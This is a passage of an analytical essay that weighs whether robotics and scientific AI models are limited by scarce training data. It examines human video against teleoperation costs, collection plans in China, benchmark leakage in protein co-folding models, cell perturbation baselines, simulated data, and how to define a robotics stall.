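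Still, revenue per hour doesn't seem to have fallen much, if at all, while volume grew at least a hundredfold. In the earlier formula, where the cost of a dataset grows as D^k, these numbers imply a k between 1.0 and 1.2. With a scaling exponent of 0.2, halving a model's error would then take 32 to 64 times as much money.

On this evidence, the price has therefore not met the threshold set earlier, which was to halve in two years while volume grows tenfold. Even so, this gives little support to the data-wall view. If supply were a binding limit, extra money would bring in few extra hours, but Maxinsights' customers spent perhaps 250 times as much and got at least 100 times as many hours. Human video is still expensive in total, though supply has so far kept up with most of the spending.

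The price could fall quickly if processing becomes cheaper. In April 2026 JD said it had cut its overall processing costs by 60 per cent, according to Gasgoo. If other companies did the same, ChinaTalk's figure of 600 yuan for preparation would drop to 240, and software alone would have cut the total cost of an hour from 700 yuan to 340, or about half. Hardware is getting simpler too. Maxinsights went from six cameras per headset to four, partly to save money. Yuan Rizheng's company uses two, mounted on a cap, because every extra camera adds footage to transmit, store and process.

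### When human video is the better buy

At the middle of each price range, an hour of human video costs 200 yuan and an hour of teleoperation costs 750, so video is the better buy only if an hour of it replaces more than about 0.27 hours of teleoperation (200/750). This break-even point ranges from 0.1, with the cheapest video and the most expensive teleoperation, to 0.6, with the most expensive video and the cheapest teleoperation.

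The exchange rates measured so far fall on both sides of that line:

| What the video replaced | Robot hours replaced per hour of video | Cost of replacing one robot hour, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data from a range of robots | Over 5 | Under 40 |
| Demonstrations of six tasks | 0.9 | About 220 |
| Further pretraining data beyond 14,618 robot hours | 0.24 | About 830 |
| Demonstrations of one task | 0.15 | About 1,330 |
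| Demonstrations of 50 tasks, in simulation | About 0.01 | About 20,000 |

At these prices, a developer should buy video for broad pretraining and pay for teleoperation when a robot has only one task to learn. Video can break even after only a few tasks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the same cooking video helped with every task, so at 0.15 robot hours per task it would pay for itself from the second task onwards.

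An average rate can also hide the fact that one batch is worth buying and the rest is not. The 0.24 in the table averages 0.43 for a first batch of 15,901 hours of video and 0.14 for the rest. A developer paying 200 yuan an hour would do best to buy only the first batch. Ma and colleagues had less reason to stop there, because most of their video came from the internet and they paid only to process it.

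But the best exchange rate may not be available at the lowest price. Li and colleagues got their best results from video shot with several cameras, which may cost closer to ChinaTalk's 700 yuan than to 200. At 700 yuan, the break-even point would be 0.93, and even the six-task rate of 0.9 would fall just short.

The price ratio is also a clue to how much buyers think each kind of data is worth. A developer who buys both will shift spending from one to the other until an extra yuan is equally useful on either. If most developers did this, a ratio of 0.27 would mean that they value one more hour of video at about a quarter of a robot hour. That is close to the 0.24 in the table, but the match is probably luck, because both numbers are rough and many sellers may be charging less than their costs.

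### Plans for ten million hours

JD announced the most ambitious collection plan in April 2026. It wants 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years, and may enlist up to 600,000 people to record it, which would average about 17 hours each if it enlists that many. According to 环球网, a Chinese news site, the collectors wear a 220-gram camera that JD designed and work in places such as shops, warehouses and homes.

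JD would need to average 13,700 hours a day to reach its target on time. In April it was processing hundreds of thousands of recordings daily, but if those were as short as AgiBot's clips, half a million would amount to about 1,500 hours. The site's reporter watched JD's collectors stock supermarket shelves deliberately slowly so that the camera would capture every movement. Generalist credits its robots' speed partly to recordings of people working at a natural pace, and recordings of slow work would lose that advantage.

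Mifeng set itself a tighter deadline. Its chief executive, Yao Maoqing, told 环球网 that the company aimed to collect 10 million hours in 2026, with 60 to 70 per cent coming from people without robots and 2 to 3 million hours from real robots. He thought this would take about 10,000 recording devices. 易玉琴 reports that by the end of August Mifeng had made 20,000 devices, twice his estimate, but had collected just over a million hours without robots, roughly a sixth of its target for that kind of data.

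The shortfall might mean that organising people is harder than making cameras, or that customers ordered less than Mifeng expected. Yao says demand exceeds supply, which supports the first explanation, but a seller has an incentive to say so. Many of the devices may also have been too new to have recorded much.

The robot part of the plan looks harder still. At the rate of AgiBot's drinks station, 36 minutes a day, collecting 2 to 3 million hours in a year would take 9,000 to 14,000 robots working every day. Mifeng may count hours more generously, for instance by including robots at work in factories. Even so, the number of robots needed may explain why most of the plan relies on people. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Goldberg making a similar point about China's state-backed centres, where he sees an "inherent slowness" in collecting data by hand, even with hundreds of workers.

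Other companies are growing quickly without using robots. Micro1, in Palo Alto, collects more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, according to Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, launched a platform for gig workers in November and says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories. The video-analysis company TwelveLabs has an American customer that wants it to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year, according to *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026).

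This growth is strong evidence that human video can now be bought in bulk, and it counts against a general shortage of recordings. It is weaker evidence that the recordings are good substitutes for robot data, because buyers may be ordering millions of hours to test whether they are. The size of the market is also uncertain. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, put the 2026 market for robot training data at 2.1 billion yuan, while Maxinsights alone forecasts annual revenue of about four-fifths of that.

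### When a low price is misleading

Public money can make data look cheaper than it is. China had at least 30 data-collection centres by the end of 2025, The Standard reports. Nearly 45 per cent of the revenue from Leju's main humanoid robot came from buyers who wanted it for data collection. These buyers included municipal development companies and a state research institute, according to Leju's stock-market filing. A city that has already paid for its robots can sell data for little more than the operators' wages, and may accept that price if the centre attracts jobs.

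Suppose such a centre sells at 500 yuan an hour when the full cost is 800. An observer who tracks only the price will conclude that robot data is getting cheap, but the supply will shrink when the subsidy ends. Conversely, a centre with many idle robots will have very high costs per hour, which an observer might mistake for a data wall when the cause is bad management or a lack of orders. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need the number of usable hours per robot, which data centres rarely publish. Contracts that pay by the hour and include no free equipment would also help.

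A glut of similar footage can push prices down without making varied data any cheaper. *The view from Skeleton Coast* (von Csefalvay, 2026) describes an abundance of first-person video and a scarcity of the data that such video leaves out. Yuan Rizheng told 向欣 that footage is duplicated because vendors hire the same labour agencies, which send the same people back to the same places to film for each vendor. One large customer looked at samples from 40 or 50 vendors and found that several were identical. An exclusive contract doesn't help much if a competitor can buy nearly the same scenes.

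Yuan argues that 100,000 hours of data from 50,000 places are worth far more than 100,000 hours from 50, and that most vendors record in few places because adding hours is easier than finding new places. He sells varied data, so he has an interest in this claim, but the experiments by Ma and colleagues support it. The price of an hour recorded in a home, shop or workshop that is new to the dataset would therefore be a better measure than the general price per hour. If the price for new places rises while the general price falls, varied data is getting scarcer even though hours are not.

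Market prices also leave out data that companies collect for themselves. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports that several Chinese robot makers have set up their own data operations because they found vendors' quality inconsistent. One of these operations, a state-backed centre in Beijing with more than 150 robots, is aiming for a million hours of data and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers. If developers make their best data in-house and buy only the ordinary kind, market prices will understate the cost of good data.

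### Ordinary video, force and touch

Ordinary household video could get cheaper under either view, so a fall in its price is weak evidence for one over the other. The views differ more over data that records force and touch. Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* points out that a camera can show a robot what an egg looks like but not how hard to hold it. Kong Chao, a specialist quoted by 环球网, thinks buyers of robot data can't yet get high quality, large scale and low cost together, and have to give up one.

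On the data-wall view, the premium for touch data should grow as developers run out of things to learn from video. Orders would rise, sellers would struggle to find enough skilled people and suitable sensors, and the price would hold or climb. On the substitution view, the premium should shrink, because a robot pretrained on cheap video would need only a few minutes of contact with real objects to learn the rest. 易玉琴 expects vendors to compete on price for ordinary chores and to charge more for complex skills, rare settings and recordings with touch. That fits the data-wall view a little better, but it is only a forecast.

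Touch data could also become routine to collect. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the RH20T dataset contains more than 110,000 robot sequences from about 150 tasks, with force, sound and touch as well as video. If somebody made a reliable sensor glove for the price of a hand-held gripper, people could record touch on the job as they now record video. The premium for touch data would then collapse even as developers bought more of it than ever. That would be evidence against the data wall, but it wouldn't show that video can replace touch.

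An observer could track the price of an hour of household video and the price of an hour of the same chores with force and touch recorded, each at a fixed standard of quality. If, by the end of 2028, orders for touch data had grown tenfold and its price had held or risen while the price of ordinary video had halved, that would favour the data-wall view for delicate work, provided buyers were still short of touch data at that price. If the price of touch data fell because developers had stopped ordering it, and their robots could still plug in cables and thread needles, that would be strong evidence for substitution.

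## Checking whether scientific models improve without new experiments

A company that runs short of robot data can pay more people to record it, but scientific measurements are often harder to obtain. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *BioEmu2* that the experiments revealing a protein's different shapes are expensive and require lengthy preparation and analysis. If models of proteins and cells keep improving without new experiments, that favours the substitution view, whereas a plateau favours the data-wall view.

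### Freezing the experiments

For this test, a researcher takes successive models whose training measurements stop at the same date and compares their errors on later experiments unlike any in the training set. The models may differ in everything else. A larger network, more computing time, simulated data and a better algorithm are all substitutes for experiments, so an improvement from any of them counts. The threshold set earlier was a 25% fall in error within two years.

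Structural biology is the best field in which to try this check. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can bind to. Since the 1970s, laboratories have deposited the shapes they measured in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They did so for other scientists rather than to train AI, so the archive is found data.

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model, learned from this archive and from databases of protein sequences. It predicted the shapes of many single proteins almost as accurately as experiments measure them. Rival groups could use the same archive, so the advance came mostly from the method. The evidence was unusually clean because AlphaFold 2 reached this accuracy in CASP, a contest in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 is still the best historical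 case for the substitution view.

AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and extended the predictions to complexes, in which a protein binds a drug, a strand of DNA or another protein. Researchers call models that do this co-folding models. Several later models use AlphaFold 3's cutoff date of 30 September 2021 for experimental structures, so outsiders can compare them on nearly equal terms, although the cutoff still lets developers use sequences added to databases since then.

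### How leaked answers produce a pass

A test is a poor measure of improvement if the model has already seen the answers. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It reports AlphaFold 3's results on 60 complexes, 21 of which were released on or before the model's training cutoff. On one type of chip, the model succeeded on 70.0 per cent of all 60 complexes but only 61.5 per cent of the 39 later ones. Those percentages imply that it succeeded on 18 of the 21 older complexes, or 86 per cent.

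If f is the share of a test that a model may have seen in training, its overall success rate would be

success = 0.86 × f + 0.615 × (1 − f)

The failure rate is 38.5 per cent with no leakage and 28.8 per cent, a quarter lower, when f is 0.4. A model with no new ability could therefore meet the threshold if 40 per cent of the test was in its training data. The older complexes may also have been easier, in which case leakage explains only part of the gap.

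In the same experiment, AlphaFold 3 scored 70.0 per cent on 60 complexes when run on one kind of chip and 76.7 per cent on the same complexes when run on another. A new model that leads by a few points on a test this small may not be better.

A cutoff date doesn't remove all the overlap between training and test data, because a laboratory that publishes a structure in 2023 may have published almost the same protein with almost the same drug in 2019. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, that addresses this by scoring each of 2,600 complexes from after the cutoff by how closely its ligand, the small molecule attached to the protein, matches one in the training data. The results indicate that co-folding models largely memorise how ligands sit in proteins.

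Older checks compared the proteins' sequences or the ligands' chemical structures. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) points out that neither comparison accounts for how the protein and ligand fit together. A new drug can bind in a pocket and position that already appear in the training data, so a model can predict the fit correctly from memorized examples.

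Which overlap between training and test data matters also depends on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that predictions of how strongly a drug binds were more accurate when the protein's family was more familiar to the model. Similarity between drugs, by one common measure, made no detectable difference. A benchmark that excludes familiar drugs but keeps familiar proteins would therefore be too easy. In *zPocket*, Portnoi, Keys and colleagues (2026) built a new benchmark from unseen pockets to test whether models can find binding pockets, because the existing benchmarks fell within the training data of co-folding models.

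Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. Many models use templates, which are known structures of related proteins, when making a prediction, so the template library needs the same cutoff as the training set. Developers also train models on other models' predictions. If the model that made those predictions was trained on later experiments, its predictions would carry some of that information past the cutoff.

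Careful tests have made this field's results look less impressive before. *PoseBusters* (2023) tested five AI programs that predict where a drug sits in a protein, using drug-protein complexes that none of them had trained on. The best succeeded 12 per cent of the time, far less often than two conventional programs. All the programs had done better on an older benchmark.

### Antibodies improve while unfamiliar drugs don't

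The study closest to a fixed-data comparison is *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), in which Jang, Kim and Ahn of the Korean institute KAIST tested AlphaFold 3 against three later models: Protenix-v1, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE. They also built SoupFold, which converts the four models' internal representations of a complex into a common form and averages them. SoupFold leaves the original models unchanged, and the small networks that do the conversion were trained only on structures released before the cutoff.

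The table gives failure rates calculated from their results, with the best later model and the best version of SoupFold in each row.

| Prediction | AlphaFold 3 | Best later model | SoupFold | Fall from AlphaFold 3 to SoupFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody with its target | 47.6% | 40.6% (OpenDDE) | 31.8% | 33% |
| Two other proteins | 25.9% | 24.1% (ESMFold2) | 21.5% | 17% |
| Protein with a ligand | 38.8% | 35.7% (ESMFold2) | 32.3% | 17% |
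| Ligands least like the training data | 71.1% | 72.2% (ESMFold2) | 71.1% | None |

Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to particular targets, and many modern medicines are antibodies. For antibodies, the failure rate fell by a third without any new structures, though over 28 months instead of two years. That figure overstates the improvement because it uses the best of SoupFold's three versions. The weakest cut failures by a fifth. On a separate set of recent antibody structures, the best reported version lowered the failure rate from 52.3 to 39.5 per cent, a drop of just under a quarter.

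OpenDDE shows where such gains can come from. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a wider network than AlphaFold 3's. Its developers used about 414,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They also relied heavily on distillation, in which an existing model predicts structures that nobody has measured and the new model trains on the predictions. General experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank fell from 70 per cent of the training examples at the start to 35 per cent in the middle. Near the end, the developers moved back towards measured structures, especially of antibodies.

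Structures predicted by an older model contain its mistakes, but they cover many proteins that no laboratory has examined. *SeedFold* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that used distillation, which means training on such predictions, to reach 26.5 million training samples. The model beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks.

Part of OpenDDE's gain probably came from concentrating on antibodies. In the KAIST tests with ligands, it succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Hua and colleagues saw little correlation between accuracy on pairs of proteins and accuracy on ligands, and they do not claim that the model is ready for drug binding.

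A better way of choosing among a model's candidate answers would raise accuracy without any new laboratory work. On new antibody structures, OpenDDE's top-ranked answer was right 66.4 per cent of the time, but at least one of its candidates was right 80.1 per cent of the time. With hundreds of attempts, that second figure approached 90 per cent. The 90 per cent is an upper limit, because some of those correct answers would be lucky and hard for any ranking method to recognise.

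The size of the improvement since AlphaFold 3 is uncertain. On the antibody part of the benchmark FoldBench, OpenDDE scored 59.4 per cent in the KAIST tests and 70.0 per cent in its developers' tests. Tamarind Bio, a company that sells access to such models, reran the test and reported a score of 76.1 per cent in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. Tamarind also used a stricter antibody test, on which AlphaFold 3 scored 60.9 per cent, OpenDDE 64.5 per cent and a version of OpenDDE specialised for antibodies 68.2 per cent. On that test, OpenDDE failed 9 per cent less often than AlphaFold 3 and the specialised version 19 per cent less often, so the improvement looks real but smaller than the threshold.

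Developers' claims that their model beats another under equal conditions also need checking. Protenix's developers describe version 1 as the first fully open model to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cutoff, model size and computing budget. In the KAIST tests, it did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary ligands and pairs of proteins, but worse on antibodies and much worse on the least familiar ligands, where its success rate was 21.1 per cent against AlphaFold 3's 28.9.

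Those unfamiliar ligands are the best evidence here for the data-wall view. The percentages are consistent with a set of 90 complexes, of which AlphaFold 3 solved 26 and ESMFold2 solved 25. Neither later model improved on AlphaFold 3, nor did averaging all four models. Another model, described in *Pearl* (2025), made errors that suggest a reason. It sometimes put a drug in a pocket that was common in the training data even though the drug binds elsewhere, as it did with an inhibitor of an enzyme that the Covid virus needs.

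### IsoDDE and the question of private data

One model may already be an exception to this pattern. Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced in February that its IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the Runs N' Poses complexes least like the training data. If AlphaFold 3 correctly predicts a quarter of these complexes, doubling that would cut the failure rate by a third. IsoDDE would then meet the threshold on the hardest test available, provided it learned from the same experiments as AlphaFold 3.

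Nobody outside the company can check this. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, a company director describes a data strategy that combines public and synthetic data with sources the company will try to license. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that the report followed extensive efforts to access drug companies' private structures, so the effect of any extra data is unknown. Gabriele Corso, a co-developer of the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still getting gains from public data.

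The antibody results support Corso's view. Five months after Isomorphic's announcement, Hua and colleagues reported that OpenDDE had come close to IsoDDE on antibodies, using public structures from before October 2021. Private structures therefore probably weren't necessary for most of IsoDDE's success with antibodies. As of September 2026, the KAIST comparison included no such replication for unfamiliar ligands.

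If an open model that keeps the 2021 cutoff doubles AlphaFold 3's success rate on the least familiar ligands by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence for substitution. If open models catch up only after drug companies contribute their structures, that would favour the data-wall view. Boltz-2 can't settle the question because its developers added new kinds of data. They trained it on simulations of moving molecules and an unprecedented number of binding measurements, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026).

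### Whether bigger protein language models predict mutations better

Researchers can also treat a protein as text, with one letter for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on large databases of these sequences and learns which letters tend to occur together. It can then score a mutation by how much less probability it assigns to the altered sequence than to the original. The usual test is ProteinGym, which contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements covering millions of mutated sequences. Researchers compare the model's ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

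If protein sequences worked as text does for ordinary language models, larger models and larger databases would both steadily improve accuracy. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of larger databases with a family of models called AMPLIFY, each trained on the public sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, didn't follow a clear scaling law. The paper infers that the field has not yet reached data saturation. But the results could also be irregular if most new sequences contained little information about the effects of mutations.

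Larger models don't reliably do better, either. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) measured how well each layer of a model could predict mutations. In the larger ProGen2 models, accuracy barely changed after about the first half of the layers, so much of the extra depth did little for this task. The newer ProGen3 models improved more steadily from layer to layer. In three tests of mutation effects, *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) found that AMPLIFY performed about as well as the well-known model ESM2 at almost half the size. The paper attributes this to how AMPLIFY's training data preserves the natural mix of proteins.

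The scaling is weak, probably because evolution and laboratory experiments test proteins for different properties. A protein database records which sequences survived in nature. An experiment may measure how brightly a protein glows or how well it withstands heat, and natural selection may never have favoured either.

Laboratory data on mutations helps more directly. *ProTEUS* (2026) describes a model trained on such measurements. Its accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data tested, though by smaller steps, so more experiments would still have helped. Better algorithms also got much more out of the same experiments. Removing the mechanism that directs the model's attention to the amino acids that changed lowered the correlation from 0.840 to 0.606.

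A developer can also try to replace the laboratory measurements completely. *MutAtlas* (2026) trained a model without mutation measurements, using the combined outputs of protein language models, models that estimate whether a sequence fits a given structure, and physical energy formulas. The method still depends on experiments, because models that relate sequences to structures rely on measured structures.

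### Predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change

Cells provide a harder test. In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up, then measure the activity of the cell's other genes. A model that predicted the results accurately could make many experiments unnecessary, since there are thousands of genes and millions of possible pairs. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose, training them first on large collections of single-cell measurements.

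Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting gene activity after a change to one or two genes (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*). None of the seven models did better than the simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), a team at the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple method that beat the best deep-learning systems (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*).

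One simple method in *Systema* predicts the average response to all the changes in the training data, whichever gene the experimenter alters. Another, for pairs of genes, averages the two separate responses. If switching off gene X raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and switching off gene Y raises it by 4, this method predicts a rise of 3 when both are switched off. Across ten datasets, these averages performed about as well as three established models.

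An average can score well only if many genetic changes affect cells in similar ways. A model that scores no better than the average may have learned only this shared response, which could be a general sign of stress. It may have learned little about the particular gene, which is what a biologist would want to understand.

These results favour the data-wall view, but less strongly than they seem to. The foundation models were trained on plenty of cells, but what they learned didn't transfer to predicting the effect of an intervention, so more perturbation experiments might be the only remedy. However, the comparison also depends on how predictions are scored. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that foundation models do better than simple baselines on some newer measures, and describes the question as still open. A future model that clearly beat the averages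 on gene-specific effects, without new perturbation data, would be a substantial success for substitution.

### When computers can supply the data

In some sciences, most clearly quantum chemistry, developers can produce training data with a computer. A program solves an approximate form of the equations that govern the electrons in a molecule or crystal, then records the energy and the force on each atom. A neural network trained on many of these results can make similar predictions much faster. Doubling the computing time roughly doubles the number of calculations of the same kind, so this data isn't a binding limit by the earlier definition.

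The results are only as accurate as the equations. The most common method, density functional theory, approximates the way electrons affect one another, and a network trained on its results learns the approximation too. The program also calculates only what a chemist thought to specify. It may predict that a perfect crystal would be an excellent battery material, but someone still has to test whether a factory can make it and whether it survives damp, impurities and repeated charging.

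A protein's movements are harder to compute. In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the forces between a protein's atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Important changes of shape may be so rare that a simulation must run for a very long time to include one. Gastegger and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained BioEmu2 on many such simulations, along with experimental and synthetic structures, to produce a protein's various shapes directly.

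BioEmu2 found about half of the shapes that simulation found for single proteins and protein complexes. Its average error in the energies of the shapes it found was 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole makes the predicted share of time a protein spends in a shape wrong by a factor of about five. Models not trained on simulations did much worse on both measures. BioEmu2 therefore learned something about movement from the simulations that it couldn't have learned from still structures alone, which supports the substitution view.

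But Gastegger and colleagues took the correct answers in these tests from simulations too. If the simulations' formulas for the forces are wrong, BioEmu2 can score well and still misdescribe the real protein. The simulations also don't show chemical bonds forming and breaking, so they leave out much of what an enzyme does.

The first BioEmu was still the best model on single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues think this is probably because its developers had adjusted it with measurements of protein stability. It also handles only single proteins, so specialisation may have helped. The researchers say BioEmu2 needs larger, high-quality experimental datasets for slow processes, such as some kinds of binding.

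A single measurement can sometimes greatly improve a model's prediction. BioEmu2 misplaced the parts of a complex of 4,020 amino acids, with an average error of 71.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). When the researchers gave it one point of contact between two of the parts, the error fell to 5.0 ångströms. GR00T 2's five robot demonstrations per task were similarly useful for such a small amount of data.

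AI weather models depend on a huge archive of observations, even though weather forecasting can look like another science in which computation replaced measurement. Developers train most of these models on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather. Forecasting centres make reanalyses by combining decades of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a physical model of the atmosphere, which estimates conditions where nobody took a reading. Governments had already paid for those readings to forecast the weather, so AI developers didn't have to collect them.

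The success of these models is therefore weak evidence of how well models would do in a science that has no such archive. But weather forecasting is an unusually fair test, because each day's new weather can't have been in a model's training data.

### An enzyme system found in existing databases

Old data can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system by searching DNA databases. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents examined the DNA around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins.

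In large viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found a family of these enzymes beside a series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that became the basis of a gene-editing tool. Ordinary search programs look for features a scientist specified in advance, so they tend to miss unexpected patterns like this one. Yoon and colleagues argue that the ability to examine data limits discovery here, because the databases double in size every four years and human experts can't keep up.

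The search needed no new experiments, but laboratory tests followed, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. The tests didn't establish what the system does. Its function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last changed on 28 October, still describes it as unknown. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, adds that any practical use remains unclear. CRISPR repeats were also a curiosity in bacterial DNA before they became a tool, so this system may still prove important, but biologists will need experiments to find out.

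The originality of the finding is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a University of Copenhagen expert who says the finding matches work that his own group had already shared with Claude. Anthropic says Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

This is another form of the leakage problem. If Claude got the idea from the Copenhagen team or from Anthropic's own scientists, the case is weaker evidence of what a model can extract from a database. Otherwise, two groups found the same thing in existing sequences, which would suggest that the archives contain more such discoveries.

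Even an undisputed discovery would be only modest evidence for substitution. Archives could hold things nobody has noticed even if the data wall is real, and these archives grow because biologists keep sequencing new samples. A better test would be whether AI can work out the function of such systems from existing data, with laboratories confirming most of its answers.

### What spending on automated laboratories shows

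Some companies are building laboratories where machines do much of the experimental work. Adaptyv's automated laboratory tests proteins designed by people or AI, and the company says its machines run the same experiments many times faster and cheaper than scientists working by hand. Anthropic used it to test proteins that Claude had designed. Anthropic has also set up its own biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this laboratory as a requirement of the company's new way of working.

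The spending on laboratories shows that the founders believe the data-wall view, but they may be wrong. Money has also gone to the other side. In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE further. That funding doesn't prove that better models can replace experiments, and some of it will pay for drug development, which also involves experiments.

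The founders' beliefs are also hard to infer from what they build. A company might want an automated laboratory because its models need more training data, or equally because they already produce good designs faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where people can verify results relatively quickly. A shortage of checking slows science, but it isn't a shortage of training data, and a model could keep improving despite it.

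The laboratories' results will be better evidence than their budgets. A useful report would give the cost of each usable measurement as orders grow, and the accuracy of a model trained with and without the new measurements. If the cost falls and the model improves, experimental data was scarce, but more spending could increase the supply, so the scarcity was not a binding limit. That outcome is most likely for quick tests, such as checking whether two proteins stick together. Machines can do little to speed up experiments that take months because a mouse has to age or a patient has to recover.

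## Recognising a stall despite rising investment

A robot company can miss a launch date or sell few robots for many reasons unrelated to data. Before treating these as evidence, an observer needs a definition of a stall that others can check, and then a way to work out the cause.

### Defining a stall

Robotics has stalled if, over 18 months, developers at least double their spending on data and models but their robots' success rate on a fixed set of real-world tasks doesn't rise. Unlike the earlier threshold, this one leaves out the cause. The tasks, objects, time limits and scoring have to stay the same, and real robots have to do the tasks, including some in places new to them. Without a fixed set, a developer that moved to harder tasks as its robots improved could report 60 per cent success for years and appear to make no progress.

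The test also has to be large. With the scaling exponent of 0.2 used earlier, doubling the data would cut a failure rate of 20 per cent only to 17.4 per cent. An observer would need about 3,500 attempts with each of the old and new policies to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gain. A test of 200 attempts would usually miss it, and the observer might then report a stall even though the field was improving as the scaling law predicts. With ten times the data, the failure rate would fall to 12.6 per cent, and about 400 attempts per policy would be enough.

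Progress is also hard to see in success rates when robots rarely fail. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent is less than one percentage point, but it removes nine in ten failures, which may determine whether a warehouse needs a person standing by. Failures per thousand attempts, or hours between human interventions, are better measures for such robots.

### Finding the cause

A stall despite rising investment counts against the data-wall view only if the money bought relevant data. A company that doubles its budget to build a factory hasn't tested that view. Even money spent on data may buy another thousand hours in the same mock kitchen, when the robot is tested in people's homes. If the hours of usable data that match the test doubled and performance stayed flat, the quantity of data wasn't the limit. The problem is then more likely to be the quality of the data, the model or the machine.

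If relevant hours hardly grew, the next step is to find out whether supply, price or demand was responsible.

| What the observer finds | Likely cause | Effect on the data-wall view |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant hours doubled | Something other than the quantity of data | Weakens it |
| Sellers left orders unfilled, or raised prices steeply as orders grew | Limited supply | Strengthens it |
| Sellers offered plenty of hours at a steady price that developers thought too high | A product too weak to repay the cost | Little effect |
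| Developers ordered few hours | Other priorities, or too few customers for the robot | None |

Evidence that data is scarce doesn't show that scarcity caused the stall if the robot's hardware couldn't have done the task anyway. A simple check is to have a skilled person steer the robot through the test remotely. If the operator succeeds, the hardware is good enough and the policy is at fault. If the operator fails, the hardware may still be good enough, because teleoperators work with delays and without a sense of touch.

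*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes faults in humanoid robots that more training data would not fix. Their batteries last minutes rather than hours. The red button that stops an industrial robot cuts power to its motors, which could make a balancing humanoid fall on someone. Makers have introduced lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall, but these aren't strong enough to support an elderly person getting out of bed. A robot with these faults could sell badly even with a perfect control policy.

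### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

The best starting point for a fixed test is *Where Autonomy Works*, a review that Rivière and Denain (2026) carried out for Epoch AI. They chose 14 tasks, looked for the best robot of any shape at each one, and placed each task in one of five stages. They counted only robots that work without human control.

| Stage | Task | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
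| Production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, over 99% reliable | Limited mobility |
| Production | Working underwater | Commercial inspection vehicles in use for years | About two hours of battery life |
| Pilot | Carrying a person through a building | Robotic wheelchairs at Narita Airport | No robot does the whole job |
| Pilot | Delivering food | Wheeled robots in Japan, drones in the US | Small delivery zones |
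| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages | An hour of uncut video from Figure, about 95% accurate | Four times slower than a worker |
| Validated in the laboratory | Folding laundry | DYNA's robots: 200,000 towels in three months, 99% accepted | Varied clothing |
| Validated in the laboratory | Tidying a bedroom | Physical Intelligence's robot in unfamiliar homes | Frequent failures at the first try |
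| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC | Battery connectors at the manufacturer CATL, 99% claimed | No attempt inside a cramped case |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Inserting small objects | Keys and earphones | No evidence with new locks or objects |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Watering plants | A Unitree humanoid with a watering can | Water on the leaves and floor |
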